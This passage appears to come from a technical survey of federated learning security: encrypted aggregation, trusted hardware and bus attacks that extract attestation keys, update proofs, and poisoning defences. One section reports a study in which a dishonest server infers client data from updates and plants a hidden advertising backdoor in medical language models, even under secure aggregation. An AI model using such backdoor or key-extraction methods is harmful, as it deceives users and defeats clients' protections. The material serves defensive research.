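DDP-SA stands for distributed differential privacy via secure aggregation, but each client adds the full noise rather than a share of it. This protects clients even if all the servers collude, but it gives up the main advantage of combining differential privacy with secure aggregation. With six clients, the most tested, the sum carries about 2.4 times as much noise as it needs. The privacy guarantee also weakens over the course of training, because $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 per round and training took 1,218 rounds. By the composition formula that Wei and colleagues use, the total is about 30 at $\delta' = 10^{-5}$,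 which is too high to put a useful limit on membership inference.

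## Encrypted computation and protected hardware

Masks hide individual updates with little overhead, but the server can only add the updates and can always read the total. Homomorphic encryption can hide the total and supports multiplication, but it requires far more data and computation. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of the server where ordinary code runs on unencrypted updates. This is fast, but clients have to trust the processor's maker. Three attacks in 2025 showed that clients also have to trust everyone with physical access to such a machine.

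### Adding two encrypted updates

Rovida (2025), in *Homomorphic encryption*, gives the basic property in one line:

$$a + b = \mathrm{dec}\big(\mathrm{enc}(a) + \mathrm{enc}(b)\big)$$

A server without the key can add two ciphertexts, and whoever has the key decrypts the result to get the sum.

A miniature version shows how this can work. The secret key is $s$ = 7, and all results wrap around at 1,000. To encrypt a value $m$, a client picks a random number $u$ and a small error $e$, and sends $u$ together with

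$$v = u\,s + 10\,m + e \pmod{1000}$$

| | Value $m$ | Random $u$ | Error $e$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 5 | 123 | 1 | 912 |
| Client B | 2 | 456 | −2 | 210 |
| Sum | 7 | 579 | −1 | 122 |

The server adds the two pairs and gets (579, 122). The holder of the key computes 122 − 579 × 7 = −3,931, which wraps around to 69. Dividing by 10 gives 6.9, which rounds to 7.

Anyone could break this version by trying all 1,000 keys. Real schemes replace $s$, $u$ and $e$ with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. Finding $s$ from many pairs of $u$ and $us + e$ is then the ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE) problem. Without the errors, an attacker could find $s$ by ordinary algebra.

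### Many decimals in one ciphertext

CKKS, which Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017, suits neural networks because it works with decimals. Its polynomials have $N$ coefficients, where $N$ is a power of two such as 8,192. One ciphertext holds $N/2$ numbers, and a single addition or multiplication acts on all of them. With $N$ = 8,192, an update with 10 million entries fits in 2,442 ciphertexts.

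CKKS arithmetic is approximate. Before encrypting, the client multiplies each number by a scale, which was 10 in the example, and rounds. CKKS doesn't remove the error after decryption, so it would return 6.9 in the example, with the missing 0.1 accepted as a rounding error. In practice the scale is much larger. If it is $2^{40}$ and the errors of all clients add up to $2^{20}$, each entry is off by about a millionth. Encrypted averaging should therefore barely affect a model's accuracy, unlike the noise of differential privacy.

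Multiplication is limited because it uses up the modulus, the number at which results wrap around. The product of two scaled numbers carries the scale twice, so the server divides it by the scale, which shrinks the modulus by the same factor. With a 200-bit modulus and a 40-bit scale, three successive multiplications leave 80 bits. A fourth would leave 40, with no room for the result. The number of successive multiplications a scheme allows is its depth. A procedure called bootstrapping restores the modulus, but it is slow. A larger modulus allows more depth but weakens the encryption unless $N$ grows too. At the usual level of security, $N$ = 8,192 allows a modulus of about 218 bits, and $N$ = 32,768 allows about 881 bits.

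Federated averaging needs no multiplicative depth, because each client multiplies its update by its share of the examples, $n_k/n$, before encrypting it. The server then only adds the encrypted updates.

### Who holds the key

In the simplest arrangement, all clients share a secret key that the server doesn't have. If one client gives the server the key, the server can decrypt every update. This is weaker protection than masking with a high threshold, where a server colluding with one of three hospitals learns only the sum of the other two hospitals' updates. Clients could also decrypt each other's updates if they intercepted them, so they still need transport encryption.

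With a threshold key, each client holds only part of the secret key. Suppose the key is 7, and A, B and C hold 4, 1 and 2. To decrypt the sum (579, 122), each client multiplies 579 by its part and wraps the result around at 1,000. The results are 316, 579 and 158, which add up to 1,053, or 53 after wrapping around. Subtracting 53 from 122 leaves 69, as before, without anyone putting the key together. In a real scheme, each client also adds a little noise to its result, because otherwise anyone could work out A's part, for example, from 316 and 579.

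If decryption requires every client's part of the key, a single honest client can stop the others from decrypting anything, but one lost connection also halts the round. Secret sharing can instead let any $t$ clients decrypt, but then $t$ colluding clients can read any single update.

Under either arrangement, the clients don't know what they are decrypting. A dishonest server could send them A's ciphertext and claim it is the sum. The clients could detect this by downloading every ciphertext and repeating the addition, which is feasible for three hospitals but not for thousands of phones.

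CKKS has a further weakness, which Li and Micciancio described in 2021. Its results still contain the encryption error, and this error helps an attacker find the key. In the example, a server that knows the ciphertext (579, 122) and learns the unrounded result 69 can write

$$579\,s = 122 - 69 = 53 \pmod{1000}$$

and solve for $s$ = 7. The same calculation works on full-size ciphertexts. Clients that decrypt the new model and return it to the server, perhaps for testing, therefore have to add noise to it first.

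### What encryption costs

A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials with $N$ coefficients each, and a coefficient takes up $\log_2 q$ bits if the modulus is $q$. The $N/2$ numbers inside would take up 32 bits each without encryption, so the data grows by a factor of

$$\frac{2N \log_2 q}{32 \cdot N/2} = \frac{\log_2 q}{8}$$

| Modulus | Growth | Update with 10 million entries (40 MB unencrypted) |
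|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 7.5 times | 300 MB |
| 200 bits | 25 times | 1 GB |
| 438 bits | 55 times | 2.2 GB |

Addition alone needs only a small modulus, but even a 7.5-fold expansion is large compared with the less than twofold expansion that Bonawitz and colleagues calculated for masks. Clients that hold the secret key can halve their uploads by sending a short seed from which the server regenerates the random polynomial $u$.

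Older systems used Paillier encryption, which supports only addition and typically turns each number into a ciphertext of 4,096 bits, or 128 times the original size. *BatchCrypt* (2020) packed many low-precision gradient entries into each ciphertext. This made training 23 to 93 times faster and cut data transfer by a factor of 66 to 101, with less than 1% accuracy loss.

Selective encryption reduces overhead further by encrypting only the entries that seem most revealing. If a client encrypts a tenth of its update under a 200-bit modulus, the message becomes 3.4 times as large, instead of 25 times. *FedML-HE* (2023), which chooses the entries by their measured sensitivity, reports about 10 times less overhead than full encryption for the image model ResNet-50, and up to 40 times less for the language model BERT.

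The unencrypted gradient entries are exact, so an attacker can search for an image that reproduces only those, as with a pruned gradient. In a fully connected first layer, a neuron's weight gradient is $c_j x$ if only one sample $x$ activates it. Encrypting the bias gradient hides $c_j$, but the visible entries still reveal the image up to its brightness and contrast. To prevent this, the client would have to encrypt the entire first layer's gradient. In a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 classes, trained on colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the first layer holds over 99% of the weights, so encrypting only that layer saves almost nothing.

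Training entirely under encryption is much harder than averaging, because the server can only add and multiply. It has to replace functions such as the sigmoid with polynomials, for instance

$$0.5 + 0.15\,x - 0.0016\,x^3$$

This polynomial stays within about 0.12 of the sigmoid between −8 and 8. At $x$ = 10 it gives 0.4, although the correct value is almost 1, so inputs that drift out of range can ruin the training. The cubic term alone takes two multiplications in a row. A full training step on a two-layer network takes about ten in a row, which use about 400 bits of modulus at a scale of 40 bits, and the server then has to bootstrap before the next step.

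*POSEIDON* (2021) made this practical for small networks by having the clients bootstrap jointly, using a threshold version of CKKS. Ten parties trained a three-layer network on 60,000 handwritten digits in under two hours, with accuracy similar to unencrypted training. That is fast for encrypted training, but an ordinary computer can train such a network in minutes without encryption.

Once clients decrypt a combined model, they can test whether a particular record was in its training data, or subtract their own contributions to learn about those of others, however strong the encryption. POSEIDON keeps even the finished model encrypted and gives users only predictions. This reveals less, but predictions can still leak whether a record was used in training.

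### A quantum attack on structured lattices

Ring-LWE is a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The lattices behind CKKS are structured, meaning that they inherit extra regularity from polynomial multiplication. This makes the encryption efficient, and cryptographers have long worried that it might also help an attacker. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits it. According to Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack covers some versions of Ring-LWE, and its running time grows as

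$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ is the degree of the polynomials and the number of polynomials in the problem stays fixed. Ignoring constants, doubling $n$ from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise this from $2^{100}$ to $2^{121}$. An exponential attack would go from $2^{1024}$ to $2^{2048}$.

The constants matter a great deal. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices. For their smallest settings, the Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that the attack needs well over $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, far more than the best earlier attacks. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and some of its other results support the security of unstructured lattices. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its standards.

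Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, sounds more alarmed. He writes that Ring-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and he expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. But he also calls the attack impractical and no imminent danger, so the two assessments are compatible. He worries that constants "can be and very often are improved". The review group also expects improvements soon and wants standards based on a wider range of designs.

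The review group mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Smart (2026) works out such an attack on Ring-LWE in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a note that ChatGPT wrote under his direction. The note does not claim a practical attack, and the method would start to help only at astronomical problem sizes.

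The attack's relevance to homomorphic encryption is less clear. The review group's cost estimate covers ML-KEM and ML-DSA, not CKKS. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that the attack needs polynomials of extremely large degree, whereas NIST's lattice standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024. CKKS commonly uses 8,192 or more, so reassurance about the standards doesn't necessarily apply to it.

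The same gap had already appeared in 2024, when Yilei Chen proposed a quantum attack on learning with errors that he later withdrew. Smart pointed out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that fully homomorphic encryption rests on the same problem. *The Paper*, a discussion on the forum of the encryption library OpenFHE, noted that the relation between modulus and degree in CKKS was closer to what Chen claimed to break than the relation in NIST's standards was.

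### How a client checks a remote machine

A trusted execution environment protects data during computation without requiring arithmetic on ciphertexts. The processor blocks all other software, including the operating system and the administrator's tools, from reading the protected code's memory, and it encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia offers similar protection for graphics processors.

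A client can't see any of this from outside, so the processor has to prove it through attestation. In simplified form:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the aggregation code as it loads.
2. The code creates a key pair and keeps the secret half in protected memory.
3. The processor signs a statement, called a quote, that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
4. The client checks the signature against certificates from the processor's maker, and checks that the machine's firmware is up to date.
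5. It compares the fingerprint with that of code which it, or someone it trusts, has inspected.
6. It encrypts its update with the public key and sends it.

Only the attested code can then decrypt the update. Because it works on decrypted values, it can clip updates, take a median or add noise before releasing the result. It can also sign the new model, which proves to clients that the agreed code produced it. The server's owner can't quietly leave out the noise or send one victim a different model, as they could under plain secure aggregation. Step 5 requires a reproducible build, so that anyone who compiles the published source gets the same fingerprint.

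A quote proves only what the processor has measured. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on this hardware, describes an attack called BadAML that exploits this limit. The host machine gives a virtual machine tables that describe its hardware. These tables can contain code, which the guest's operating system runs with access to private memory. If the quote doesn't cover the tables, the host's owner can use them to compromise the virtual machine, and the client will still see a correct fingerprint.

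### Federated learning on protected hardware

Google's new Gboard system works on this principle. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes the underlying design. A phone ties each upload to a policy that lists the permitted programs, and a key service, which also runs on protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to a program whose attestation matches the policy. Phones can therefore upload their data and disconnect, whereas masking requires enough of them to stay connected until the round ends. The design let Google spread uploads evenly over the training run, and so use about half as much noise.

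Meta's *PAPAYA* (2022) uses the hardware more sparingly. Each client adds a random mask to its update and sends the result to an ordinary server. The protected code receives only the short seed that generates each mask. If clients with the values 5, 2 and 4 choose the masks 30, 50 and 60, the server adds up 35, 52 and 64 to get 151. The protected code releases the sum of the masks, 140, and the server subtracts it to get 11, the sum of the original values. With 1,000 clients and updates of 40 MB, this keeps 40 GB of updates out of the protected memory. Because each client chooses its mask independently, clients can join at any time.

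*PPFL* (2021) used protected hardware on phones as well as on the server. A phone's protected memory was too small for a whole model, so the system trained one layer at a time. The overhead on the client was at most about 15% in processor time, 18% in memory use and 21% in energy consumption. Clients had no access to the protected layers' weights, which made it harder for them to attack each other.

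Large models need graphics processors. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 by Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, mostly because of data transfers between the main processor and the graphics processor. The benchmark didn't cover training, where machines transfer data more often. Even so, all these overheads are far smaller than a 25-fold increase in message size.

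### Three attacks on the memory bus

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory module and its socket. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; a way around SEV-SNP attestation |
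| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX signing key, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Signing keys for SGX and TDX attestation, in about 15 minutes; signing keys from a program under SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM redirects memory addresses while the machine is running, whereas WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. They work because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB, compared with 1 TB now.

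Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, show how an eavesdropper gets from repeated ciphertexts to a key. To sign a quote, the processor picks a secret random number $k$ and works through it a few bits at a time, each time fetching an entry from a table in memory. The attacker records the ciphertext of every table entry, watches which ones the processor fetches, and so reads off $k$. A signature on a message with fingerprint $h$ consists of two public numbers $r$ and $t$, which satisfy $t\,k = h + r\,d$, where $d$ is the signing key. It follows that

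$$d = \frac{t\,k - h}{r} \pmod{p}$$

with a public modulus $p$. One signature is enough.

The attacker needs control of the operating system as well as physical access. The equipment can monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so Chuang and colleagues altered the operating system to place the relevant data there. They also had to empty the processor's caches repeatedly to force the data onto the bus. A server's owner has time to do all this, but a visitor to a data centre would find it difficult.

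With the key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any quote on any computer. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different machine as their own, and ran graphics workloads without protection while appearing to have it. In federated learning, a dishonest server operator could forge quotes without attacking the real aggregation server, using a key extracted from one genuine processor bought second-hand and taken apart at home. Clients would complete all six steps above and encrypt their updates for an ordinary computer whose owner could read them all.

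Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope and plan no fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so processors already sold will stay vulnerable. This position is defensible if the machine stands in a well-guarded data centre, but it does little for clients who chose the hardware because they don't trust the machine's owner.

### Proving where the machine stands

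The natural response is to check who has the machine as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues report that deployments have begun to verify that a processor is in a known data centre, and that some accept only processors on a list. A hospital consortium could easily keep such a list. WireTap recommends against letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes, so protected hardware is not a simple solution for training runs that anyone can join.

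Standard quotes don't show where the processor is. As the Ritual employee explains, a TDX quote from Google's cloud carries no Google signature, so someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a quote that looks the same. Intel has designed an endorsement that lets an operator vouch for a specific processor, but had not released the tools when the article appeared. Microsoft and Amazon do sign such statements for their clouds, but clients then have to rely on the cloud company's own account of what is running.

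A signature from the operator also can't protect clients from the operator itself, or from a government that compels it. According to the same article, US authorities issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Google owns the servers for Gboard, and the hardware is supposed to keep Google out. Attestation still makes it harder for a rogue employee to read uploads, but users have to trust Google to keep interposers out of its data centres.

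If three operators run the same aggregation code on the same updates, a single honest one is enough to expose a false result. But each operator then holds every update, so an attacker has to break into only one to read all the updates. Clients can avoid this by splitting each update into random parts and sending one part to each operator, as in the scheme by Wei and colleagues. An attacker would then have to compromise the hardware of all three operators to read the updates.

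## Checking updates that are hidden

Masks and encryption protect honest clients from a prying server, but they also hide false updates from a server that wants to reject them. The argument that these goals conflict has three steps:

1. To recognise a poisoned update, a server has to compare individual updates.
2. Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption hide individual updates.
3. Protection against extraction therefore shelters manipulation.

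Suppose again that nine honest clients send 0.1 and an attacker sends 9.1. Under secure aggregation, the server can recover only the total of 10, which could equally come from ten clients that each sent 1. Without the individual updates, the server can't compute their median, which would have excluded the attacker's value.

Both premises have exceptions. A server can limit an update's size without comparing it with other updates, and a protocol can reveal more than the total without revealing every update.

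### Proving that an update is small

To enforce norm clipping on a hidden update, the server needs evidence that the update's norm is within the limit. A zero-knowledge proof can provide this evidence without revealing anything else about the update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added such proofs to secure aggregation.

The client first commits to each entry $w$ of its update by sending

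$$c = g^{w}\,h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public, $r$ is a secret random number, and results wrap around at a large prime. The commitment hides $w$, but the client can't later claim a different value. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them. With $g$ = 2, $h$ = 3 and results that wrap around at 23, client A commits to 5 with $r$ = 2 and sends 12. Client B commits to 2 with $r$ = 3 and sends 16. The product, 192, wraps around to 8. If the server then learns that the random numbers add up to 5, it can divide out $3^5$, which leaves 13. This is $2^7$ after wrapping around, so the sum is 7.

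A client can show that an entry lies between 0 and 255 by committing to its eight binary digits and proving that each is 0 or 1. Limiting the length of the whole update also requires a proof about the sum of its squared entries. That proof is not enough on its own, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped around at 100, for example, the square of an entry of 10 would count as 0. Clients therefore also prove that every entry is small.

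The table shows how long a whole training round takes with 48 clients. In the third column, each client proves that the length of its update is within a limit. In the last column, each client proves that every entry in a random sample from its update is within a limit. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the figures marked with an asterisk.

| Model | Secure aggregation alone | Length proofs | Sampled entry proofs |
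|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 19,000 weights | 2 s | 131 s | 20 s |
| Small photographs, 62,000 weights | 2 s | 280 s | 38 s |
| Small photographs, 273,000 weights | 21 s | 2,250 s* | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text, 818,000 weights | 881 s | 5,623 s* | 1,114 s |

Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, but clients transferred 24 to 37 times as much data as with secure aggregation alone. For an update with 262,000 entries, the length proof took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slow one, and the client uploaded 75 MB instead of about 1 MB. At the same rate, a keyboard model with 10 million weights would need about 100 minutes on the fast machine and a 2.9 GB upload per round.

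Sampling works because the server chooses the entries after the client has committed to them. If 0.5% of the entries exceed the limit, about 3,700 random checks miss them all with a probability of $10^{-8}$, however many entries the update has. But an attacker who alters a single entry would probably escape detection. Sampling is also unsafe for length proofs, because one unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

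### Clients that check each other

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has clients verify each other's proofs. Each client splits its update and a proof into secret shares and sends one share of each to every other client. The recipients condense their shares of the proof into short summaries, which the server uses to check the proof. An error-correcting code recovers the right answer even if some recipients lie, as long as at most 32 of 100 clients are malicious. The server then adds up only the updates that passed.

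This method can enforce any formula that applies to one update at a time, including a comparison with a public reference update. It can't compute a median or Krum, which need the other clients' updates. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without poisoning. But each client's work grows with the length of the update, the number of clients and the number of malicious clients the system must tolerate.

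*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) compares these systems with the two versions of ACORN and with a new protocol it introduces. In the table, $n$ is the number of clients, $\ell$ is the length of an update, and $C$ is the number of clients that help with decryption. The table omits constant factors.

| Protocol | Exchanges between server and clients | Computation for an ordinary client | Finishes despite malicious clients |
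|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | $\ell n^2$ | Yes |
| RoFL | 6 | $\ell \log n$ | No |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | $\ell \log n$ | No |
| ACORN-robust | $6 + \log n$ | $\ell \log n + \log^2 n$ | Yes |
| Armadillo | 3 | $\ell + C$ | Yes |

In practice, ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 clients. Armadillo requires about 1.6 times as much computation from each client, but computes a sum up to 8.9 times faster because it uses fewer exchanges, and the server must wait for slow phones in each one. Both protect privacy only against a server that follows the protocol. According to Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, some earlier systems are claimed to protect privacy against a malicious server, but nobody has proved this for the versions that check updates.

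### Backdoors within the limit

In the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, norm clipping barely reduced targeted attacks. Lycklama and colleagues found that the result depends on how common the targeted inputs are and how often the attacker takes part.

Without a limit on the length of updates, one malicious client among 30 could plant a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update. A limit stopped this. In a further test, the limit was 1.5 times the median length and the attacker took part in every round. Its attempts to make the model read ordinary 7s as 1s succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training. When it targeted only 7s with a stroke through the stem, as many Europeans write them, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. A similar attack, which made a photo classifier mistake one airline's planes for trucks, took 500 rounds to reach 50%.

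Honest clients' updates undo the attacker's changes for ordinary 7s, which are common in their data, but changes for crossed 7s persist because few honest clients have any. Changes tied to an artificial trigger persist for the same reason, since honest clients have no examples of it. The limit on length also applies to each update and not to their sum over time, so a client with a thirtieth of the weight in the average can move the model by 2.5 times the permitted length in 75 rounds.

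Lycklama and colleagues consider such continuous attacks unlikely when the participants are phones, because an attacker would have to control more than 1% of them to be selected often enough. This reasoning doesn't apply to a hospital consortium, where every member usually takes part in every round.

### Revealing more than the total

The second premise is weaker if the server sees the sum of the updates from each small group of clients. *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) divides clients at random into groups of four or five, and the server applies a robust rule to the group sums. Nath and Kasyap tested the scheme only in simulation. It hides individual updates with entangled quantum states, but ordinary masks would allow the same grouping.

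Grouping clients makes an honest majority harder to achieve. With groups of five, most groups are free of attackers only if fewer than about 13% of clients are malicious. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, about eight of the 20 groups contain at least one attacker, and rejecting those groups would also exclude about 32 honest clients.

Summing updates over small groups also weakens privacy. With 11 million weights and 100 records per client, a record's own term in the membership test stands out by a factor of about 148 in a sum over five clients, compared with 33 in a sum over 100. Clients must also trust that the grouping is random, because a server that could choose the groups might put a victim among four colluders. In Nath and Kasyap's version, each client reports its largest entry and the server scales all updates by the highest report, so a malicious client could report a huge number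 and shrink everyone's values until they are lost in measurement noise.

Another option is to use two servers that don't collude. Each client splits its update into two random parts, as in the scheme by Wei and colleagues, and sends one to each server. Together the servers can check a proof about the update without reconstructing it. With the kind of proof that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues adapted, the update stays private if at least one server is honest, but the check is reliable only if both are. Clients upload twice as much data as usual, or barely more than usual if a short seed generates one of the parts. The sum of the updates stays exact.

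Finding a second operator is the main obstacle. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it would have to be independent and do as much work as the first. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit organisation. A hospital consortium is in a better position because its members are already separate organisations with an interest in the model.

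A server can also compute some robust rules under encryption. Krum needs the squared distances between updates, which require only one level of multiplication. Ten clients form 45 pairs, and an update with 10 million entries fills 2,442 ciphertexts, so one round takes about 110,000 ciphertext multiplications, or about nine minutes at five milliseconds each. The key holders would then decrypt the distances, which reveal who has unusual data but not the updates themselves. A median is much harder because it requires comparisons. The server has to approximate these with polynomials, which are least accurate when two values are close. Lycklama and colleagues consider general-purpose secure computation too computationally demanding to be practical for such rules.

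If clients trust the hardware and whoever has physical access to it, a trusted execution environment can run any of these rules at close to normal speed and with the rule's usual accuracy. But Meta's system couldn't compute a median, because that requires every client's value for an entry, and the system loads only the seeds of the masks into protected memory.

### A server that plants a backdoor

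Even if every client's update is sound, the server can alter the combined model. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models that answer medical, legal and mental-health questions. The models had 7 to 8 billion weights. Four clients trained them, or six when the clients' data differed.

The server had none of the clients' data, but it inferred from their updates what kind of text they were training on. It used this to alter the finished model once, just before release. When a user asked for a clinic, for example, the altered model included an advertisement in its answer. The table shows the results for one medical data set, where another language model rated the answers to ordinary questions.

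| What the server used to alter the model | Answers with the advertisement when triggered | Quality of ordinary answers (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 7.69 |
| Invented medical questions and answers | 93% | 4.67 |
| Public medical data from another source | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data, for comparison | 95% | 7.47 |
| Text inferred from the clients' updates | 95% | 7.41 |

The server could have planted a backdoor without the updates, but the model's ordinary answers would have become obviously worse. By analysing the updates, the server could hide the change. In several tests, analysing 5% of them was enough.

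Secure aggregation didn't prevent the attack. When the server saw only summed updates, the advertisement still appeared in 98–100% of triggered answers, and the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 0.4 points of the unattacked model's. The sums covered only four or six clients, so the result doesn't show how much a server could infer from a sum over thousands. Secure aggregation also doesn't guarantee that the server will return the correct model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server may have simpler ways to influence answers, such as adding hidden instructions when the model is in use.

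Clients could partly defend themselves. A client could notice the final alteration because it changed the model 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as a normal round, although an attacker could make a smaller change. Further training on honest data also weakened the backdoor, reducing its success rate from 95% to 80% after 20 steps and to 8% after 100, with five question-and-answer pairs per step.

### Checking the server's sum

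Verifiable aggregation lets clients confirm that the server has added their updates correctly. In *EIFL*, Liao, Li and Wang (2026) do this by reducing each update to a single number. Suppose A, B and C send (5, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2), which add up to (11, 6). The clients agree on random weights, say (3, 7), and multiply each entry by its weight:

| | Update | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | (5, 1) | 22 |
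| Client B | (2, 3) | 27 |
| Client C | (4, 2) | 26 |
| Total | (11, 6) | 75 |

The three numbers add up to 75, which matches the weighted sum of the correct total. If the server returned (12, 6), the clients would get 78 and reject it. But a server that knew the weights beforehand could return (18, 3), which also gives 75. The notary scheme that Rajabi and Toorani tested has this weakness. Liao and colleagues avoid it by deriving the weights from a fingerprint of the server's result, so any change to the result also changes the weights.

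With 100 clients, the check adds about 8 KB of data per client, whatever the size of the model. For 100,000 weights, it took about 0.17 seconds out of 8.8 for the whole protocol. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on three image data sets, mainly because the protocol rounds weights to 16 bits.

The server in this protocol also never sees the combined model, because it adds up masked updates and the clients remove the masks themselves. The server in the advertising attack would then have had neither the summed updates nor the model it altered. Verification alone would expose the alteration only if clients also checked the final release. If they access the model through the server's website, they can't tell which version they are using.

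Large models are a problem mostly because adding and removing the masks takes so long. Liao and colleagues timed a single-threaded prototype on at most 100,000 weights. If its running time kept growing at the same rate, a model with 8 billion weights would need about two hours per round for the check and nearly eight days for the masking. Training only 5% of the weights would cut the masking to about nine hours, and better software would cut it further. Zhu and colleagues likewise expect that ELSA, which also protects against malicious servers, would require a lot of resources for models with billions of weights.

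More fundamentally, this kind of verification assumes honest clients. A client colluding with a server that changes the total can adjust its own number to match. Liao and colleagues exclude this case, citing earlier work that found verification infeasible under such collusion. Their check therefore can't simply be added to a defence against poisoning, which assumes that some clients are malicious.

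### Combinations that exist and combinations on paper

Supeksala and colleagues conclude in their review that no single technique is sufficient, and recommend combining several. They propose, for example, splitting updates into secret shares and then encrypting the shares homomorphically. They give no measurements for this, and note that there is no comprehensive model yet of the overhead of such combinations. The extra encryption would help if the holders of the shares colluded without having the key, but every share would grow to the size of a ciphertext.

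The review also suggests decrypting updates inside protected hardware and adding noise there before releasing the result. Google has built such a system for its keyboard models and tested it on millions of phones. The review says this combination protects privacy even if the host machine is compromised. That is true only while the hardware stays secure, because an attacker who can read the protected memory can see the exact updates before the noise is added.

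Proofs combined with lattice encryption have been slow in tests. Lycklama and colleagues needed 208 seconds to prove a limit on only 8,192 encrypted entries with one proof system and 4.7 hours with another, compared with 5.5 seconds for their own commitments. Zhu and colleagues tried secure aggregation with added noise against the dishonest server, and the attack still succeeded every time. But their noise multiplier was only 0.0001, which leaves the results with and without a client's data 10,000 standard deviations apart after a single round. The test is therefore weak evidence about differential privacy at a useful strength, which they couldn't reach without ruining the model.

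Length proofs and differential privacy look like natural partners, because the privacy guarantee requires someone to enforce clipping. Lycklama and colleagues say that the two combine well, but didn't test them together. Much depends on who adds the noise. Suppose 6,500 phones add it in shares, with 10 million weights and a total noise multiplier of 5.16. Each phone's share is small in any one entry, but over the whole update its length is

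$$\frac{5.16}{\sqrt{6{,}500}} \cdot \sqrt{10^7} \approx 202$$

times the clipping limit. A proof about the noisy update would have to permit that length, and a malicious client could then send a poisoned update about 200 times longer than clipping allows. To keep the limit meaningful, clients would have to prove separately that they drew their noise at random, or leave the noise to the server or to protected hardware and trust it to add enough.
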